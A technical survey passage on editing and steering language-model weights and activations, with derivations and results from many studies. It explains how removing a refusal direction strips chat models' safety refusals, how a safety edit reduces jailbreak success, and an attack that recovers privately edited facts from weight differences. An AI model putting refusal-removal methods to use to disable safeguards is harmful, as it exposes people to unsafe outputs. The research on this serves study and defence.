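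Newer methods try to control the size of the accumulated change. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that the edited weights grow abnormally large as a model collapses. Its remedy delayed the deterioration more than fourfold on average, and was the only method tested that showed no clear decline over roughly 20,000 single edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the durability of several recent editors to a shared normalisation step, which keeps updates bounded and nearly perpendicular to each other. Removing that step caused immediate collapse. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts, and gives examples of correct answers after 20,000 edits, where AlphaEdit and other methods often failed. A few thousand edits is therefore no longer a general limit, but a model that recalls its edited facts may still have lost other abilities.

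### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, which runs a model three times. In the first run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and predicts "Seattle". The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the prediction wrong. The third repeats the noisy run but restores the activation at one token and layer to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information the model uses to produce the answer.

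Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. ROME edits also generalised best when made at the last subject token in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

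The agreement was between averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it held for individual facts. The study took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing reveals where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 still changed them.

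These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, a second model, and fine-tuning instead of ROME. When they tried variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation. The strongest positive relationship appeared when the edit used the same noisy input as tracing. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute, which is plausible because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

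Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit is evidence of where a model encodes what was edited. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, in the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. An earlier method used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units of its attention layers) and made answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector at those heads. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that it worked much worse at 16 random heads. On its own, that result looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

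Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with trained edits. For any set of heads, they trained rank-one updates that wrote only through those heads, making truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely. Edits at the 16 probed heads did about as well as training the attention output matrices without this restriction, but edits at 16 random heads often did just as well. They also trained edits at 24 random single heads. Five of these matched the unrestricted training, though none of the five heads had a high probing accuracy. The probed heads' original advantage had come from how the earlier method constructed its vectors.

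The experiment restricted only the output direction. The input direction could read from every head in the layer, so even a "single-head" edit could depend on information from the others. The experiment therefore shows that the change can be written in many places, but it is weaker evidence about where the model represents truthfulness.

A defender of localization can also argue that where a model carries information is a separate question from where an edit works. Hase and colleagues hold that tracing reveals where a model carries factual information as it processes a prompt, even though it does not identify the best layer to edit. Tracing also drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the probed heads kept a slight advantage when the test involved choosing between given answers rather than generating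 one. These heads may therefore have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, although Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence.

A successful edit alone is no longer enough to infer where a behaviour is located. It shows that changing the edited place is sufficient to alter the behaviour. To claim that the behaviour is located there, one needs at least a comparison with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere, and to claim that the place is necessary, one needs further evidence.

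### Recovering the edited subject from the update

An edit does reveal one thing reliably, which is the subject that someone edited. ROME's update Δ has rows proportional to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Multiplying it by C on the right cancels the inverse:

ΔC = (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Every row of ΔC is a multiple of the subject's key, k*. In the two-dimensional example, the rows of Δ are multiples of (1, −1), and (1, −1)C = (1, 0), which is k*. Anyone who has the weights from before and after the edit can compute Δ by subtraction.

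*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) used the rank-one form to identify which layer and which kind of relation an edit had changed. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the algebra of the update in an attack that recovers the subject. The attacker runs the original model on a list of candidate names and finds the names whose keys best match the rows of ΔC. One generic prompt per name is enough, because the key barely depends on the rest of the text. For a batch of N facts, the update normally has rank N, and the rows of ΔC are combinations of the N keys.

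Sun and colleagues tested the attack on batches of 10 to 100 facts, written with MEMIT or AlphaEdit into three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. It recovered 93–100% of the facts' subjects on average. For 100 CounterFact edits made with MEMIT in Llama 3, it recovered 99%, compared with 68% for a method that used only the models' outputs. A second stage searched for prompts on which the edited model's output had become unusually certain. The attacker then gave these prompts to the original model and recovered the original answer within 20 guesses for 74–81% of the CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

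This matters most when an edit is meant to remove private information, since publishing the edited weights can then reveal what the edit removed. The attack requires both sets of weights, a candidate list that includes the true subject, and an estimate of C. For MEMIT, 100 text samples gave a good enough estimate.

Sun and colleagues' defence mixes the keys of unrelated, real subjects into the input direction. The edit still writes the same value for k* as long as the direction's dot product with k* stays the same. At a moderate strength, this moved the true subjects from an average rank of 51 in the attacker's list to 394, with no loss of efficacy for MEMIT. But the mixed direction disturbs other keys more than the original direction, which disturbs them least. At the highest strength they tried, AlphaEdit's efficacy fell from 94% to 46%.

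## Adding a direction while the model runs, from 2022

Erasure and fact editing both change an activation by an amount that depends on the input. Activation addition leaves the weights alone and gives every input the same shift. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

h' = h + m v

where v is a fixed steering vector and m is the strength. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain v and where they add it.

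### From trained vectors to contrasting prompts

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested whether adding a single vector could make a frozen model produce a particular sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. For each target sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as likely as possible. They then gave the model only this vector and a token that marks the start of a text, and compared the output with the target using BLEU, a measure of overlap that is 100 for a perfect match.

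The score depended on the layer. A vector added after the attention layer of block 6 scored 100 when added at every token and 99.8 when added only at the first. A vector added at the embedding scored 34, and one added just before the unembedding scored 7.

To get a sentiment direction, Subramani and colleagues extracted vectors that each encoded one Yelp review sentence, 100 positive and 100 negative, and subtracted one group's mean from the other's. They multiplied this difference by a chosen strength and added it to the vectors of new sentences. At strengths up to 1, "the desserts were very bland" did not change, and at 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty". Changing positive sentences to negative worked less well. At 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" turned into a repetitive string about bitter taste, and at 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant." Overall, the method did about as well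 as a model built for changing sentiment, but worse than methods adapted from machine translation.

This approach needs a separate optimisation for every sentence. Turner and colleagues, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), replaced the optimisation with two runs of the model. They recorded the activations at one layer for two contrasting prompts, subtracted one from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the input of the same layer on a new prompt. They too found that middle layers worked best. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of steering as a way to adapt models, gives "Love" and "Hate" as an example of a contrasting pair.

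Two prompts differ in more than the intended feature. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in late 2023, reduces this problem by averaging the activation differences over many pairs, each with one example that shows a behaviour and one that does not. The method adds this average, which is the difference in means, to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt.

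The honesty direction described earlier follows work by Zou and colleagues (2023). Researchers can add it to the activations or use it as a training target. Wehner and colleagues describe using it to train a LoRA adapter so that the model itself produces activations closer to that direction. Later methods also train the steering vector itself, as Subramani and colleagues did, but to produce a behaviour instead of a particular sentence.

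### An experiment on truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, added vectors to the outputs of individual attention heads. They had noticed that probes on the activations of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy at answering questions. They wanted to close that gap without retraining the model.

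Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about subjects on which people often hold false beliefs. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. For every attention head, they recorded the output at the last token of each pair and trained a linear probe on four fifths of the data. On the remaining fifth, the probes for many heads did no better than chance, while the best, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy.

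They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output x of each selected head to

x + α σ θ

where θ is the head's truthful direction and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ. The strength α therefore counts standard deviations, which makes it comparable across heads. They repeated the shift for every token the model generated. For θ, they compared the probe's direction, the difference in means, and a direction found without labels for individual answers.

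Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. The second grade matters because a model can avoid every falsehood by always answering "I have no comment". Li and colleagues also graded some answers by hand and found that the automatic judge slightly overestimated truthfulness.

By adding a handful of fixed vectors, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The gains were smaller on three other datasets, and raising α made answers more truthful but less helpful. A second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, still did better than chance, so one direction per head did not capture everything the head represented about truth. Later experiments by Wang and Veitch cast doubt on whether the selected heads play a special role, but not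 on the gain in truthfulness.

### Effects that vary with the input

An average such as 65.1% does not show which answers improved and which got worse. Tan and colleagues (2024) examined steering vectors input by input and found that the effect varied widely between inputs and between behaviours. On some inputs, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. According to *Centered Ablation*, such studies measure the result of steering but do not derive it, so they cannot predict where a vector will do too little or ruin the output.

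The geometry of the activations offers one explanation. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, model the activations with and without a concept as two normal distributions, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋. The direction that most quickly raises the log-odds of the concept at the activation x is

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x)

The best direction depends on the input x unless the covariances are equal. If they are, x cancels and the best direction for every input is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which is the difference in means when Σ is the identity matrix.

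A one-dimensional example shows how adding a fixed vector can make an activation look less like the concept. Suppose activations with the concept have mean 1 and variance 1/4, and those without it have mean 0 and variance 1. The formula gives 4(1 − x) + x = 4 − 3x. At x = 0, this is 4, so increasing x makes the activation look more like the concept. At x = 2, it is −2, so increasing x has the opposite effect, because x is already above the narrow range typical of the concept. Zhu and Khalili's method, which uses the input-dependent direction, did as well as a fixed vector or better on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). However, real activations may not be normally distributed, and this account covers only the layer where the direction is added.

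The effect of adding a vector also depends on the layers after it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced how a vector for refusal takes effect by blocking one path at a time. Fixing the attention scores to those of an unsteered run, so that the vector could not change which tokens the model attended to, made little difference. Most of the vector's effect through attention passed through the values, the vectors that W_V produces. Removing only the vector's direct contribution to the values caused 73.4% of the loss of effect that came from fixing the values entirely. Because W_V is a matrix, this contribution is m W_V v for every token, apart from the rescaling by normalisation. It is therefore fairly uniform, which suggests that much of the variation between inputs comes from how later layers respond to it.

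A model sometimes overcomes the effect of the added direction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the subject of body positions while it answered a maths question. The model could drift off topic, then correct itself and return to the question. They tested only harmless subjects, so the result doesn't show whether models also resist steering towards harmful ones.

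### Better estimates and more concepts

Part of the unreliability comes from poor estimates of the direction. In a difference in means, a few examples with very large differences can outweigh the rest. If nine pairs differ by (1, 0) and a tenth differs by (0, 10), the average is (0.9, 1), which points slightly closer to the outlier than to the other nine. Scaling every difference to length 1 first gives (0.9, 0.1). *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that this scaling improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts on Gemma 3 27B and never worsened it by more than a point. It did not help on Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the lengths of the differences varied less.

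Another approach learns the direction from a nonlinear predictor. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which the journal *Science* published in February 2026. Their Recursive Feature Machine trains a predictor f of the concept on a model's activations and computes the matrix

M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

over the data. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest at x. The method uses M to rescale the activations, giving more weight to the directions that matter for the prediction, and trains f again. After several rounds, the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue becomes the concept vector. If f were linear, with f(x) = w·x, every gradient would be w and M would be w wᵀ, so the method would return the direction of an ordinary probe. With a nonlinear f, it finds the direction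 to which the prediction is most sensitive on average.

An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the method must also decide which way to steer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the sign by correlation with the labels, and does the same for vectors from principal component analysis and from linear and logistic regression.

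Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting cannot. It still produces one direction per layer and applies it to every input in the same way. According to UC San Diego, the researchers' next steps include adapting the steering to specific inputs.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) tested far more concepts than the early studies did. It steered models along 1,035 pairs of opposite features, in both directions, with 24 neutral prompts per pair, and the steering worked in all three model families tested. Each unit vector was multiplied by the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a strength of 0.25 means a quarter of that length in any model. The score was the harmonic mean of three grades, for expressing the feature, staying relevant to the prompt and writing fluently. This mean is zero if any grade is zero, so a vector had to do well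 on all three to score well.

### An added vector is a bias

Intervening while the model runs needs special code, so it would be more convenient to store the vector in the model's weights. Whether this is possible depends on whether "weights" includes biases. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats activation steering as a change to a layer's bias. Glass and colleagues (2026) write that an added vector cannot be absorbed into the weights, by which they mean the weight matrices.

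A layer with a bias b computes Wh + b. Adding m v to its output gives

Wh + (b + m v)

so replacing b with b + m v has exactly the same effect. It doesn't matter that this layer writes only one of the terms that make up the residual stream, since adding m v to one term adds it to the sum. Li and colleagues' shifts inside attention heads are also a bias. The output matrix W_O turns a constant shift c in the heads' outputs into W_O c, which is another constant.

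Zhu and Khalili give the general rule. If an intervention changes a layer's output x to Mx + c, for any fixed matrix M and vector c, then the new parameters are

W' = MW and b' = Mb + c

Activation addition has M = I and c = m v, so it changes only the bias. The scaling edit has M = I − a d dᵀ and c = 0, so in a layer without a bias it changes only W. LEACE changes both W and the bias, because its offset μ contributes to c.

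Adding a vector is equivalent to changing a bias only if the vector is added at every token. Contrastive activation addition doesn't add it at the tokens of the user's prompt, and Subramani and colleagues sometimes steered only the first token. A bias is added at every token, so storing such a vector as a bias would also change how the model processes the tokens these methods skip.

In practice, many language models have no bias to edit. GPT-2 has one in each layer that writes to the residual stream, but Llama models do not. Adding a bias changes the architecture, and software written for the original model may not load the modified one. That leaves the matrix W, which is what Glass and colleagues mean by "weights".

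### Imitating a bias with a constant input direction

A change ΔW to the matrix reproduces the addition only if ΔW h = m v for every input h that the layer receives. No matrix can do this for all possible inputs, because doubling h doubles ΔW h. But a layer receives only some of the possible inputs. Suppose ΔW does work for all of those. Then the vector

k = ΔWᵀv / (m|v|²)

satisfies k·h = 1 for every one of them, as taking the dot product of both sides of ΔW h = m v with v shows. Conversely, if some k has k·h = 1 for every input, the rank-one update

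ΔW = m v kᵀ

adds exactly m v each time. An exact imitation therefore exists only if the inputs have the same nonzero component along some direction. A bias always meets this condition, because it is equivalent to an extra input that is fixed at 1.

Practitioners have proposed an approximate version of this. Activations in language models often have a few outlier directions, along which they are much larger than along other directions and almost the same for every input. If k points along such a direction and is scaled so that k·h averages 1, a rank-one update acts almost like a bias. If k·h stays within 6% of 1, the update adds between 0.94 and 1.06 times m v. Software that accepts LoRA adapters but not changes to activations could then apply a steering vector without any training.

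The steadiest k is not always the outlier direction itself. Let the inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ. Among all k with k·μ = 1, the variance of k·h is kᵀΣk, and it is smallest for

k = Σ⁻¹μ / (μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

where it equals 1/(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary little, as it did in LEACE. With μ = (10, 0) and the covariance from the erasure example, Σ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]], the obvious choice k = (0.1, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.17. The best choice, k = (0.1, −0.1), lowers it to 0.14 by cancelling noise that the two coordinates share.

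The inputs to the edited matrix must have a constant component along the direction. An MLP down-projection takes neuron activations as input, so a direction that is constant in the residual stream doesn't work there. The component must also stay constant on text unlike the sample used to estimate the direction. Otherwise the update behaves like any other rank-one adapter, which *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes as "a steering vector with an input-dependent weight".

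That dependence can also be useful. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) convert a steering vector into rank-one updates to individual attention heads and MLP neurons, and let the shift vary. They set k in proportion to Wᵀv, which makes each update a scaling edit with its own strength. The strength depends on how closely the component's average output aligns with v, and is zero where the alignment is weak. They report that, at equal performance on other tasks, these edits beat the best activation steering method they tested by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness.

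### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, proposed a weight edit meant to act like a constant push. Their aim was to make chat models refuse more harmful requests. They took the difference in mean activations between 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions and scaled it to length 1 to get a safety direction ŝ. They then changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream by

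ΔW = α ŝ w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the mean of the rows of W, and α is the strength. They describe the result as "a small, consistent push" towards refusal.

How consistent it is follows from the definition of w̄. If W has n rows w₁, ..., wₙ, then

w̄·h = (w₁·h + ... + wₙ·h)/n

Each wᵢ·h is one coordinate of the layer's output Wh, so w̄·h is the mean of those coordinates. The edit adds α ŝ times this mean, so the push varies as much as the mean does. If a two-dimensional layer outputs (3, 1), the mean is 2 and the edit adds 2α ŝ. If it outputs (1, −3), the mean is −1 and the edit adds −α ŝ, which pushes away from refusal. Unlike the steadiest k, which is computed from the mean and covariance of the inputs, w̄ depends only on the weights.

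Even the direction of the push depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Reversing the sign of the whole residual stream, and of every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Both ŝ and w̄ change sign, so ΔW stays the same. But ΔW would have to change sign to have the same effect on the reversed stream, so the same recipe would push this equivalent model away from refusal. There is therefore no algebraic reason to expect a positive α to increase refusals, and the evidence for the method is its measured results.

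Those results were consistently positive for the nine safety-trained models that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested. The table shows five of them before and after the edit. The last column gives the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from the WildJailbreak collection.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Successful jailbreaks (%) |
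|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |

The edit's side effects were largest in the smallest models. Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate of answering harmless requests fell by 7.2 percentage points, and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 4.4 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.6 points in any of the nine models. Jailbreaks still often succeeded against several of them, and Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend using the edit only alongside other defences.

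The choice of layers also mattered. In the two models examined, editing only the layer that supplied ŝ had a modest effect, and refusals stopped increasing once the edit covered about 30–40% of the layers. Results varied considerably when the layers were chosen at random. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that each matrix has its own mean output, so editing some layers may have a much stronger effect than editing others, or even the opposite effect.

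The edit also depends on a good estimate of ŝ. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. To get a usable direction, they computed ŝ with a system prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful requests, then removed the prompt. With this ŝ, the edit raised the 3-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 50% to 86%. When they computed ŝ without the prompt, the edit lowered the rate to 33.6%, and two of the other three models also refused less often than before the edit.

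## Removing or amplifying a direction in the weights, from 2024

Unlike activation steering, a weight edit needs no special code. Anyone who loads the edited file gets the changed model, which runs as fast as before. The scaling edit W' = (I − a d dᵀ)W changes the output of a single matrix. In 2024, researchers began applying it to every matrix that writes to a language model's residual stream. Setting a = 1 gives weight orthogonalization, which prevents these matrices from writing anything along d.

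Much of the interest came from work on refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction largely stops open chat models from refusing requests, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) build on this result in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*.

### Editing the weights or ablating the activations

Directional ablation removes d while the model runs. Whenever a layer adds its output to the stream, the intervention replaces the stream h with Ph, where

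P = I − d dᵀ

Weight orthogonalization instead replaces every matrix W that writes to the stream with PW. The two procedures give identical activations and outputs. The proof uses two properties of P. It is linear, so P(x + y) = Px + Py. And applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, because dᵀd = 1:

PP = I − 2d dᵀ + d(dᵀd)dᵀ = I − d dᵀ = P

Let e be a token's embedding, and let layer i write Wᵢzᵢ. The vector zᵢ may depend in any nonlinear way on the stream before layer i, including the streams of other tokens. With ablation, the stream starts as Pe and each layer changes it to

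hᵢ = P(hᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢzᵢ)

With edited weights, it also starts as Pe, and each layer changes it to

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + PWᵢzᵢ

Suppose the two streams agree at every token before layer i. The network's nonlinear parts then receive the same inputs in both runs, so both runs compute the same zᵢ. Because P is linear, the ablated stream becomes Phᵢ₋₁ + PWᵢzᵢ. The previous step already removed d from hᵢ₋₁, so Phᵢ₋₁ = hᵢ₋₁, and the ablated stream equals the edited one. Since the streams agree at the start, they agree after every layer.

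### What the proof requires

Wang and colleagues prove the equality for the outputs of attention layers and MLPs. For a whole model, the edit must also cover everything else that writes to the stream. Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky include the token and positional embeddings in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024). Positional embeddings are vectors, one for each position in the text, that models such as GPT-2 add to the token embeddings. Any bias b that a layer adds to the stream must become Pb. If the edit misses one of these parts, whatever that part writes along d stays in the stream, whereas ablation removes it immediately.

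The ablation has to act after every attention layer and every MLP. If it acted only at the end of each block, the block's MLP could still read what the attention layer had written along d. The ablation must also remove the same direction from every matrix. If it removes d₁ from an early layer and d₂ from a later one, the early layer can still write along d₂.

Normalisation can bring a removed direction back, because it usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain as well as rescaling the vector. With d = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (4, −3) has no component along d, but gains of 1 and 0.5 turn it into (4, −1.5), whose component along d is 1.2. When a layer normalises its input, the effect is the same in both runs, so the proof still holds. But Gemma 2 models also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the stream, so orthogonalising the matrix does not keep d out of the stream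 in these models.

Tied embeddings need care for the same reason. Many models use one matrix as both the token embedding and the unembedding, so an edit to one changes the other. The score for a next token y is e_y·n, where e_y is the token's row in this matrix and n is the final stream after normalisation. The edit changes the score to

(Pe_y)·n = e_y·n − (d·e_y)(d·n)

If normalisation only rescaled the stream, d·n would be zero and the scores would stay the same. The normalisation's gains can make d·n nonzero, and then the edited model's output differs from the ablated model's. Giving the unembedding its own unedited copy of the matrix makes the two outputs match again.

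### Partial removal and amplification

The equality fails at other strengths. Suppose three layers write 4, 2 and 2 along d, and a = 0.5. The table shows the component along d after each layer, assuming the three contributions stay fixed. In a real model, later layers would respond to the changed stream.

| After | No intervention | Edited weights | Scaling the stream after each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
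| Layer 1, which writes 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 2, which writes 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3, which writes 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Editing the weights halves each layer's contribution once. Scaling the stream halves layer 1's contribution three times, layer 2's twice and layer 3's once, leaving a total of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. With n layers, editing the weights multiplies layer i's contribution by 1 − a, while scaling the stream multiplies it by (1 − a) to the power n − i + 1. These factors agree for every layer only if (1 − a)² = 1 − a, so a must be 0 or 1.

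Amplification makes the gap much larger. A 50-block model writes to the stream 101 times, counting the embedding. At a = −0.1, edited weights increase the embedding's component along d by 10%, while scaling the stream after every write multiplies that component by 1.1¹⁰¹, or about 15,000. Glass and colleagues' statement that amplified weights match the corresponding scaling of the activations is true of each layer's output, but not if the scaling acts on the whole stream after every layer.

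An intervention on activations that does match the edited weights leaves the stream unscaled and scales only the copy that each layer reads. Let S = I − a d dᵀ. With edited weights, the stream after layer i is

Se + SW₁z₁ + ... + SWᵢzᵢ = S(e + W₁z₁ + ... + Wᵢzᵢ)

so the next layer reads S times an unscaled sum. This holds at every strength, as long as the unembedding also reads the scaled copy.

### Setting the component to a constant

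Without an offset like LEACE's, removal sets the component along d to zero. Allbert and colleagues instead replace it with a chosen constant c:

x' = x − (d·x)d + c d

They estimated directions for 179 personality traits in Llama 3 8B and set c to a multiple of the average component on text that shows the trait. Unlike amplification, this can induce a trait when the input has none of it. When asked how to enter a new market, the model with the "shy" direction gave a stammering answer that suggested starting small. Only multiples between 1.3 and 1.4 were useful. Lower values hardly changed the answers, and higher ones garbled them.

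Editing only weight matrices is enough to hold the component at c throughout the network. One removes d from everything that writes to the stream, then adds c d to every row of the token embedding. Each token enters the stream with exactly one row, and no later layer writes along d, so the component equals c at every depth. Adding the same vector to every row is a rank-one change, and it works as a bias because the embedding's input is a list of zeros with a single 1, so its entries always sum to 1. This gives the embedding an exactly constant input direction, which other layers have only approximately.

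### Edits on the input side

An edit can also stop a layer from responding to a direction in its input:

W' = W(I − k kᵀ) = W − (Wk)kᵀ

The layer then ignores the component of its input along k, but can still write in any direction it could before. For example, let both d and k be (1, 0), and let

W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]

For the input (3, 1), the original output is (5, 1). The output-side edit (I − d dᵀ)W gives (0, 1), which has no component along d. The input-side edit gives (2, 1), because the second coordinate of the input still contributes 2 along d.

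The direction k must lie in the layer's input space. For W_Q, W_K, W_V and the first MLP matrix, the input is the normalised residual stream, so k can be d once the normalisation gains have been multiplied into the matrix. For the MLP down-projection, k is a pattern of neuron activations, as in ROME.

An input-side edit can stop one layer from reading a feature while leaving it available to all the others. Editing the input side of everything that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, has nearly the same effect on behaviour as editing the output side of everything that writes to it. The only difference comes from normalisation, because the input-side edit acts after the layer has rescaled the full vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, (5, 0) has length 5 and its part perpendicular to d has length 4. If the layer rescales its input to length 1, that part ends up with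 length 1 under the output-side edit, which removes d before rescaling, and 0.8 under the input-side edit, which removes d afterwards.

The output-side edit removes the component along d, but after the input-side edit, a probe on the stream could still detect the feature, even though it no longer affects the output. Detecting a feature in an edited model therefore does not prove that the edit failed to stop its influence.

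### Fewer refusals of safe requests

Chat models sometimes refuse safe requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "how do I kill a Python process?". Wang and colleagues looked for a direction whose removal would reduce these false refusals without weakening refusals of harmful requests. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 safe requests that models often refuse and 128 plainly harmless ones.

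This direction alone was not specific enough. Removing it from Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. It overlapped with the direction for refusing harmful requests, r. They therefore subtracted its component along r, which gives a direction w perpendicular to r. Removing w leaves an activation's component along r unchanged, since w·r = 0:

r·(h − (w·h)w) = r·h − (w·h)(w·r) = r·h

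With this correction, compliance with harmful requests was 3.1%. The next table gives results for five models before and after removing w. A separate classifier judged whether each answer to the 128 harmful requests fully complied, which is a stricter test than the search for stock refusal phrases used for the percentages above.

| Model | Safe but often refused requests answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
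|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 3.2 → 2.3 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 3.1 → 6.1 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 1.6 → 5.4 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 1.6 → 2.3 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 2.3 → 0.8 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

The safe requests in the table come from the same collection that supplied the direction. On OKTest, a separate collection, the share of answered requests changed by between −1 and +6 percentage points, so the benefit transferred only partly. The small rise in harmful answers for two models is about four or five requests out of 128.

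Subtracting only part of the component along r makes the model less cautious than subtracting all of it. Llama-2-7B-Chat declined to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking with full subtraction, but gave the steps with partial subtraction. But compliance with harmful requests also rose, faster in some models than in others.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding r to make the model refuse more. This lowered its scores on general tests, except on TruthfulQA, where the score improved because the model declined more questions. Removing w hardly affected the general test scores.

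### Shorter answers in five models

Glass and colleagues (EMNLP 2026) amplified a direction to make answers shorter, then tested whether the effect survived further training. They used five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated the direction by comparing activations on prompts that invite long answers with activations on prompts that also ask for a very brief summary. Doubling the component along this direction in every layer made the output degenerate, so they searched for different strengths for different layers that shortened answers but kept predictions on unrelated prompts close to the original.

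On 300 test prompts, all asking for a very brief summary, the edit cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The answers were already short without the edit, so the result does not show how much it would shorten answers to ordinary prompts.

In a separate set of edits, they removed or weakened the refusal direction, which lowered the average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then gave all the edited models two kinds of further training, both of which could change every weight. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate 262,144 example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models learned to produce answers that a separate reward model scored highly, and this reward model gave low scores for complying with harmful requests.

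The table shows how much of each edit's effect remained after training. "Effect kept" is the edited model's difference from the original model after training, divided by the same difference before training. It is 100% if the full effect remains, 0% if the original behaviour returns, and negative if the behaviour moves past the original in the opposite direction.

| Model | Original answer length | After the edit | Then fine-tuning | Or RLHF | Refusal effect kept, fine-tuning | Refusal effect kept, RLHF |
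|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 38% | 100% |
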